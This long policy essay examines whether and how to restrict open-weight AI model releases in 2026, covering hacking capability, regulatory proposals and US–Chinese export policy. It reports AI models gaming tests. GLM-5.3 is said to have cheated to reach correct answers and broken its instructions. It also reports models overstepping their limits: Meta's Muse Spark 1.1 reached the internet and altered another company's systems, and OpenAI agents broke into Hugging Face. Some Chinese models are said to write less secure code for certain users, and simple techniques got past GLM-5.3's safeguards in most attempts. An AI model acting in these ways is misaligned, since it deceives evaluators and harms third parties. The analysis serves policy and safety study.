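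However, this way of counting can mislead. If ten developers each release a model slightly better than the last, and each release adds five break-ins, every release looks fairly harmless compared with the one before, but together they add 50. And if every developer expects somebody else to release an equal model soon, they may all go ahead when none would have done so alone.

The comparison can also go out of date within weeks. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, but NIST found that July's Kimi K3 was better. A release can prevent harm too. If hospitals used the new model to find and fix their own security holes, break-ins could fall.

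### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights expect large benefits from them. In the text Microsoft published, they accept that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace. But they argue that outside researchers can examine open-weight models, find their flaws and develop better safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also consider it risky to rely on a few closed models, which could be stolen or might fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

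In its reply a few days later, Anthropic rejected a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter. It argued that banning American businesses from using these models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But it did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers when access is wide. It thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted tests before release to settle the matter.

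Anthropic slightly overstated its opponents' position, since the signatories wrote only that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. The two sides do disagree about when to act. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for a product its maker can recall, but copies of a released model may be all over the world by the time it has demonstrably harmed someone.

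Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that supporters of open models often compare them to Linux, an open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison works well for research, because outsiders can study an open model closely and tell every developer what they learn. It works less well for repairs, because a bank that runs Linux wants the latest security fix, while an attacker using an open model has no reason to install a safer version.

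Anthropic's main example is biology. It fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while developing a defence would take several years even in the best case. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. If attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, the defenders could do well in software but badly in biology.

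This is a good reason not to generalise from hacking, although it concerns what models might become able to do and doesn't show that they can do it now. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, but a model that answers such questions may answer them badly.

### When closed models refused to help

The best example of an open model helping defenders comes from the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what they had done.

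Hugging Face first tried closed models, but they were no help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting a log full of real attack commands from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The log also contained references to passwords and other credentials, none of which left the company.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Providers could solve part of the problem by relaxing the safeguards for security teams they have checked. OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a company under attack may not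 have time to register, and might still not want to send its secrets to an outside provider.

A small clinic would probably find Hugging Face's advice harder to follow because it lacks the servers and staff. Commenters on the company's report disagreed about how much hardware such an analysis needs.

The incident is stronger evidence for keeping existing open models available than for releasing more powerful ones. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was still good enough for this job.

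### The study of GLM-5.3

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in mid-August. In the company's own tests, it scored 84.5 per cent on a benchmark for finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a benchmark for turning real flaws into working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave the model to selected security partners and published the weights after two weeks of safety tests with them. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons before.

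On 29 September, Anthropic published its own study of the model's skill and safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build exploits (working methods of breaking in through a security flaw) from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), compared with 56 (14 per cent) for Claude Mythos Preview. This difference could easily be due to chance.

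Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards by simulating attackers who used simple techniques to get around them. The techniques worked on GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never on Claude with its safeguards in place. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but accept that defenders can benefit from it too.

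Independent tests support the finding about GLM-5.3's skill, which matters because Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers come to fear open ones. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote, ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that some of the model's multi-stage attacks succeeded when the security company Irregular tested it. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions. A model that cheats can score above its real ability, but one that ignores instructions also gives people who want to use it safely another reason to worry.

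GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have added a good deal of capability compared with other open models. Compared with closed models, it widened access by giving everybody a skill that Anthropic had offered only to organisations it trusted. The comparison with ordinary tools is less alarming, because, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out, researchers without such a model could already find many of the flaws that Mythos was finding. But finding a flaw is only the start of an attack, and GLM-5.3 can also build the exploit.

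The risk added by releasing GLM-5.3's weights has probably shrunk since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, because an attacker without GLM-5.3 could now download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, is sceptical of the warnings. According to Blanco, he noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This offers limited reassurance, because victims can't necessarily tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face published its report in July, it had the intruders' whole log and still didn't know what model they had used. A month is also a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have it traced.

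Lambert argued in an earlier article, which 4o4-ai summarises, that weights alone don't make anyone an effective hacker, because an attacker also needs computing power and software to direct the model. That is a fair objection, but free software of this kind has since spread widely.

### Who is behind the autumn's attacks?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct an AI model through an attack, and their makers originally designed them for security teams to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

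The frameworks need a model to direct. The NCSC names two cheap sources, "capable open models or illegal API resellers", but doesn't say how many attacks used each. The illegal resellers sell access to a closed model without its provider's permission, for example through other people's accounts. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) also reports that criminals can use open models, which let them avoid monitored services, or buy altered models and AI hacking services on underground markets.

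The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but the timing is weak evidence that the model caused it, since the frameworks and resold access could have produced the same rise. An August report that open-source AI agents had attacked Taiwan's government is also hard to interpret, because an open-source agent is only the program that directs the model, and the model itself may be closed.

Even a precise count of attacks that use open models can overstate the risk those models add, because some attackers would otherwise use closed models. Suppose that 60 of 100 attacks use open models and 40 use resold access to closed ones. If the open models disappeared, half of the attackers who had used them might turn to resellers. That would leave 70 attacks, so open models would have added 30, not 60. Providers would have some power over those 70, because they can close a resold account once they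 notice it.

According to the NCSC, the frameworks exploit no new kinds of weakness and use tools that a typical attacker would already have. But they work faster and more cheaply than people, which can make a large difference. Suppose an attack succeeds against one company in 100 and brings in $50,000, so each attempt earns $500 on average. An attacker who has to spend $2,000 worth of time on each attempt will not bother. If an agent can do the work for $20, the same attack becomes very profitable.

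Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had reported in its annual review that AI was helping people find very large numbers of security flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if AI-assisted attacks rose from a low level or partly replaced attacks that people used to carry out by hand.

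The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because automatic defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. This makes it less likely that wide access will favour defenders straight away. But the agency says that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. An organisation that leaves old flaws unrepaired is at risk from both open and closed models.

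### Models that nobody can download

Some people think the debate about open weights distracts from a more urgent danger. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the companies with closed models don't have AI under control either, because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably do what people want. Closed models are also about six months ahead of open ones, so they will reach any dangerous level of ability first. If closed models turn out to be safe and open ones dangerous, the safe models can help the world prepare during those months.

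Recent events give this argument some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, not to a criminal with a downloaded model. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have internal models far more powerful than any they sell. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) attributed the changed risk to the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models. Anthropic wrote in July that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Rules about publishing weights would not affect such a model.

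The opposite view is that people in the industry are too relaxed about open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that many developers of open models build in few safeguards, and that users can remove those. A lab that discovers a danger in its internal model can stop using it, but nobody can stop the use of an equally capable model that another developer publishes six months later.

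The value of a six-month delay depends on the danger. Defenders against hacking made good use of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, when Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, and the Linux project was still fixing more than a thousand a month in October, after GLM-5.3 came out. But six months is enough to make a lot of software safer, while Anthropic estimates that a defence against an engineered virus would take years.

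## Where could the line between open and closed release be drawn?

Irene Solaiman described six ways to release a model in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In the most closed, nobody outside the company can use the model. In a staged release, the developer lets a model out in steps and watches what people do with it, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A developer can also host the model on a website, or sell access through an API so that customers can build it into their own software. A more open option is to let people download the weights, sometimes only with the developer's approval. A fully open release adds the training code and data.

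Each step toward open release lets outsiders do more and leaves the developer with less control. Most of the argument is about the step from API access to downloadable weights, because a developer cannot reverse it.

In July 2024, the NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended against restricting open weights for now because it found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It also wanted audits of the strongest closed models, since their abilities are a good indicator of what open models will later be able to do. Six months later, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some closed models but not on published weights. *The open-weight paradox* takes its title from this gap. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and began to promote open models.

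American officials have since become stricter, but only about closed models. In July, Fortune (2026) described their dealings with the labs as a licensing regime that the officials denied having. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the voluntary testing framework of August 2026 covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills but exempts American open-weight ones. The administration still hadn't published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

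### Nine proposals and four tests

A good rule would remove a lot of risk, preserve competition, be enforceable, and do little damage when officials make a mistake. The table gives a rough judgement of nine proposals on each count.

| Proposal | Risk removed | Competition preserved | Enforceability | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every sufficiently capable model before release | High, if the tests are good and apply worldwide | High, if weaker models are exempt | Good at home, poor abroad | Permanent if a dangerous model passes, some months if a safe one fails |
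| Make open weights wait a fixed time | Low, unless foreign labs wait too | Low for domestic open developers | Good at home | Every safe model loses the same months |
| Give weights only to vetted institutions | Moderate, until a copy leaks | Moderate | Poor, because one leak is enough | Permanent after a leak |
| Train models without dangerous knowledge | Perhaps high in biology, low in hacking | High | Fairly good, because outsiders can test the result | Legitimate researchers lose useful knowledge |
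| Exempt weaker open-source models from some duties | Low | High | Good for companies that do business in Europe | Low |
| Put duties on the companies that host models | Moderate | Fairly high | Good for large hosts, poor for private servers | Low, because officials can change the duties |
| Require export licences | Low once any copy is public | Low for foreign customers | Good only before publication | Foreign customers leave and may not return |
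| Ban some foreign models | Low | Low | Poor | Customers have to rebuild their products |
| Exchange antitrust protection for scheduled releases | Depends on the tests | High | Good while labs want the protection | Permanent if a dangerous model passes |

### Testing before release

Anthropic wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

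The same test result could justify different decisions for open and closed models. Suppose a model can plan an attack on a power grid once someone has removed its safeguards. A provider that keeps the weights might still sell access safely by monitoring its customers, but a developer that publishes the weights has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore remove them too and train the model further on dangerous tasks, as an attacker might. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before it published the weights.

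Tech Brew suggests that the White House may have exempted open models because users can remove their safeguards, which would make a safety review rather ineffective. This is a good objection to testing how well a model refuses requests, but not to testing what it can do, because a model that can do nothing dangerous without safeguards doesn't need them.

The exemption also gives labs a reason to publish a model's weights, the one kind of release they can't undo, because doing so could let them avoid a review. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that this plan would excuse the new model from a review that a closed model of the same ability might face.

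But no test will be perfect. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, 2 of them dangerous, and the test correctly classifies 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 90 per cent of the safe ones. On average it will stop 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 safe ones a year, so half of its refusals will be mistakes. It will also pass a dangerous model about once every five years. A stricter test might miss only 1 per cent of dangerous models but refuse 30 per cent of safe ones. It would pass a dangerous model about once every fifty years, but refuse 5.4 safe models a year. The stricter test seems sensible for models that could help someone engineer a virus, but excessive for models that could help someone write spam.

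Critics suspect that testing would amount to a ban on open release. In the headline of an article on Anthropic's position, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The accusation would be fair if developers could pass only by showing that they can monitor users and withdraw the model, since no one can do that once the weights are published. It is less fair if they can pass by showing that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

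### A fixed delay behind the frontier

A rule could instead let developers publish weights a set time after equally capable closed models appear. Officials could then watch how people misuse a closed model, and fix the flaws it finds, before everyone can download one that is just as capable. The NTIA's view of closed models as an early warning offers some support for this, although the agency did not propose a delay.

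Twelve months sounds cautious. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, according to the estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, also cites, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. If the delay applies only to American labs, events might go as follows:

| Month | Event |
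|---|---|
| 0 | An American lab starts selling a closed model with a new hacking skill |
| 4 to 7 | A Chinese lab publishes weights with the same skill |
| 12 | American labs may publish weights with the same skill |

Criminals can therefore download the skill five to eight months before the delay ends. In month 12, the American weights match a closed model from month 0, but the best Chinese weights already match closed models from months 5 to 8. Few developers would have reason to choose the American model, and American companies would have little reason to build one.

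The delay would reduce risk if an American lab would otherwise have published the skill first. That was unlikely in December 2026, when the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

A more sensible rule would end the delay as soon as anyone released equally capable weights. American developers would then lose little, but foreign labs would in effect decide when the delay ended. If the Chinese labs also waited a full year, the same rule would keep the skill off public download sites for five to eight months longer. The benefit of a fixed delay depends almost entirely on whether foreign labs also observe it.

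Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, proposes releasing models in stages without a fixed date. As SmarterX describes it, access would start with a monitored API and widen, up to a full release of the weights, only when the evidence supported it. Unlike a fixed waiting period, this lets a model that causes no trouble move faster. But the developer would judge the evidence, and a company that needs attention or investment may be too easily satisfied.

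### Vetted institutions

A developer could give weights only to universities, hospitals and security firms that it has checked. These institutions could study the model closely and run it on confidential data. Small companies and hobbyists would probably be left out, and no independent host could sell the model cheaply to the public.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Even if every institution is careful, the risk of a leak grows with the number of institutions that hold the weights. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with ten institutions and 63 per cent with a hundred.

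Vetting therefore suits a short period with a few partners better than a permanent arrangement. Z.ai, for example, gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners two weeks before publishing the weights. For longer studies, a developer could let researchers work with the weights on its own machines, where copying them would be much harder.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

If a model never learned how to make a virus more dangerous, removing its safeguards would not reveal how. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion weights, then trained the model on such texts, as an attacker might. It resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, and its unrelated abilities did not suffer. But the model could still use dangerous information in its prompt,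 so an attacker with the right scientific papers could get around part of the protection.

Anthropic also sees promise in modular training, which it has worked on with the company AE Studio. The idea is to keep one kind of knowledge in a separate part of the model, so that a developer can include it for some users and leave it out for others. A lab could then sell the full version to vetted biologists and publish the weights of a version without the dangerous part.

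Both methods would barely affect competition, since anyone could still download, host and adapt the model for ordinary work. They probably suit biology much better than hacking. A model can do excellent legal or programming work without being able to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, but finding a security flaw takes nearly the same skills as repairing one. Removing those skills would also make the model worse at writing secure software.

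### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties but does not specify which weights a developer may publish. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer then doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

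The exemption for open models ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. A model with 30 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so it can qualify. With 400 billion weights and the same data, the total rises to about 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the model is presumed not to qualify even if its developer releases everything.

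This principle is sensible because it spares small open developers some paperwork and treats the most powerful open and closed models alike. The number of training operations is a poor measure of danger, though. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That put one of the best open models of early 2025 well below the line. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but by then thousands of people may have copies.

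### Duties on hosts and users

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A law could require every company that hosts open-weight models to check who its customers are, watch for attacks and close abusive accounts. Hosts could then restore much of the monitoring that a developer loses by publishing weights.

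Such duties would cover a lot of use, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. But an attacker needs much less than full capacity, and can rent an empty server and load the weights onto it. The cloud company then has the customer's name and payment card details but can't easily tell what the model is doing. The attacker could also use a host in a country without these rules.

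Hosting duties are the easiest of the nine proposals to correct. If they proved too strict, lawmakers could relax them the next month and customers would still have the models. To keep prices low, lawmakers would need to exempt the smallest hosts or give them simple monitoring tools.

### Banning foreign models

In July 2026, some American officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's Amodei objected that a ban would do nothing about misuse or his main worry, that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States has. Masnick adds that the ban's supporters were reusing the arguments for banning TikTok, which mixed national security with fear of China.

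A better reason to worry about some Chinese models is the safety of their own customers. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, independent tests found them far easier than American models to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) and to hijack, and several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. These are good reasons to keep such a model out of a power station or a ministry, but they hardly justify stopping a small shop from using it to sort receipts.

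A general ban would also be hard to apply. A company that buys software from a supplier may not know that the software contains one of the many modified versions of Qwen. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and let other countries lead in open models.

### An exchange: antitrust protection for open weights

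The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes to get more open models by attaching a condition to an antitrust safe harbour. The leading labs have asked Congress for the safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation by Chinese companies. Under the proposal, a lab that used it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

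The proposal responds to a problem with American open models. Companies release them voluntarily and irregularly, so a software firm can't plan its products around the next one. The big labs don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, which US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer regards as a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios. Developers who want downloadable weights therefore tend to start with Qwen or DeepSeek. If American releases were regular, hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks could compete to sell American models at close to the cost of computing, as they already do with Chinese ones.

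The Manhattan Institute describes a pact with a pro-security side and a pro-competition side, which it considers a minimal intervention in the market. Every six months, a lab submits a version of its model to independent testers, who check whether it would help someone build a weapon or attack a network. If the version passes, anyone may download it. Between releases, the lab can tell its rivals which accounts seem to be copying its models, and the rivals can block those accounts without fearing an antitrust suit.

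Laws that let the leading companies cooperate could also help them stay ahead. Unlike an unconditional exemption, the plan would require regular releases, which would give their competitors something to build on. It is also easier to enforce than most release rules, since a lab that missed its deadline would lose the safe harbour.

However, the labs may not want the safe harbour enough to release model weights in exchange. Suppose sharing evidence of distillation would protect $500 million of a lab's annual revenue. The lab should accept the trade if publishing an older model would cost it $300 million, but refuse if it would cost $800 million. Labs are therefore least likely to give up the models that customers value most. The legal risk of sharing information about threats is also fairly low already, and Congress may reduce it further without asking for anything in return. *Antitrust Uncertainty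 and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security. A lab that already had this protection would have little reason to trade its weights for it. Congress could also offer protection for joint slowdowns, which the labs would value more, but such slowdowns are much more likely to hide a cartel.

A second difficulty is that weights released a year after the closed model would trail the best Chinese open models by five to eight months, just as they would under a fixed delay. To attract many developers, American weights would have to appear within about four to seven months, while the closed version was still earning good money. A lab could also satisfy a loosely written rule with a weak model, or submit one that it expected to fail the tests. Congress could deal with the first trick by requiring each release to be about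 as good as the best open model already available. This would also limit the added risk, because criminals would already have something similar.

Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that the United States doesn't leave their development to China. Public funding would avoid the bargaining by paying developers who want to publish instead of pressing reluctant ones. But the government would have to fund each new generation, while the Manhattan plan uses models that companies are building anyway.

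### What export controls can still do

According to Lawfare, the June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. The order did not cause these releases, because neither model could have been built in a day or two. But within a day, foreign customers who had lost access to Claude had a new alternative in GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the best closed models.

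Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because a government can stop a shipment of processors but not a file already stored on servers in many countries. Anthropic also favours stricter chip controls, because Chinese labs with fewer chips would find it harder to train the next dangerous model. However, these controls affect every model a lab trains, including harmless ones.

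According to Just Security, if the government applied export licences to open models themselves, developers would have to identify every user, which would end open access. The controls would probably hold back American innovation and would do little about misuse at home. Just Security recommends judging each model separately.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public. Defenders used the time to repair software, but roughly five months later GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits. Controls on a closed model can therefore give defenders time, as long as nobody has published an equally capable one.

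### China has not settled its policy

Any line the United States draws would depend heavily on Beijing, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. Webster describes a Chinese government that wants both openness and control. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but in the same speech he asked for security and for measures against losing control of AI. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. According to The Wire China (2026), the options went as far as forbidding public release.

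Open weights bring China large benefits. They spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and skilled staff to Chinese start-ups, and undercut expensive American models. Foreigners can also run the models on their own chips, which helps Chinese companies that don't have enough chips to serve everybody. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that Chinese chipmakers can design their chips for open models.

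Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases, because the Chinese government already watches the domestic internet closely enough to trace anyone who used a model to organise a revolt. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to end them. A copy of GLM-5.3 could be used to attack a bank in Shanghai equally well whether it was stolen or downloaded.

By August, Beijing was moving towards three tiers of release, according to Cheung and Wang. Companies could freely release models with basic abilities, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the most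 sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

The draft is milder on other models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. Most AI technology would remain free to export, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the controls would not apply to anything already public. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

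The two governments would therefore draw the line in nearly opposite places. In June, the United States treated API access to a closed model as an export, but it has not restricted published weights. China would not restrict API access but would monitor the transfer of the technology itself. Each approach suits the country's companies, since the leading American labs sell access and many Chinese labs give their weights away.

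*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the October draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights, with consequences for countries that rely on them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is not shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a month after the draft appeared, which supports this calmer view. But a ministry can refuse even a simplified licence, and it could use that power first on the models that foreigners want most.

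### Countries that rely on open weights for independence

Few countries can train a frontier model, and the June order showed the rest how suddenly Washington could cut off access to an American one. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers handle about 88 per cent of American companies' API use, and presents open weights as a way to own AI instead of renting it. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open models, but foreign governments have their own good reasons to want a model that no supplier can switch off.

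Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) covered a June panel at which one speaker expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least slightly, to American frontier ones. Another feared "a Huawei model on steroids", in which poorer countries come to depend on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems. Sharma (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives away the weights, sells the cloud services and equipment around them, and ends up with countries that depend on it.

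Downloaded weights protect a country against losing the model it has, but they don't guarantee access to the next one. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a year-old model will handle tasks only an eighth as long as a new one can. A country that lost access to new models would keep its translation services and clinic software, but it would gradually fall behind in research and network defense. Countries can reduce this risk by using open models from several countries, keeping local copies, and choosing hardware and software that run all of them.

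These countries also have reason to resist a strict international line. A rule that kept the best weights in the United States and China might make other countries safer from criminals, but it would leave them more exposed to both governments. They would be more likely to accept the rule if it came with guaranteed access.

### Could governments share the testing?

Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because such weapons threaten China too. There are small signs of common ground. In September, according to AsiaOne, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A month later, China's commerce ministry justified its draft controls partly by citing the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own, a danger that also worries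 American officials.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, any government can test the model without asking permission, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. The testers can then warn defenders, and their results can give the developer a reason to be more careful next time, but testing after publication can't prevent the release. To prevent a release, China would have to test the model beforehand and let foreigners see enough of the results to trust them.

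The two governments might not need to share a model's weights or secrets to do this. They could agree on a few dangerous tasks, each test its own companies' models, and tell the other whether a model had passed. Once a model's weights were public, officials could check some of the reported results by running the same tests. This would expose a false report about an open model within days, though too late to recall the model. Agreeing on what counts as failure would be harder. If China reviewed only the risks to itself, for example, it could approve a model that is safe for Chinese banks but dangerous for Brazilian hospitals.
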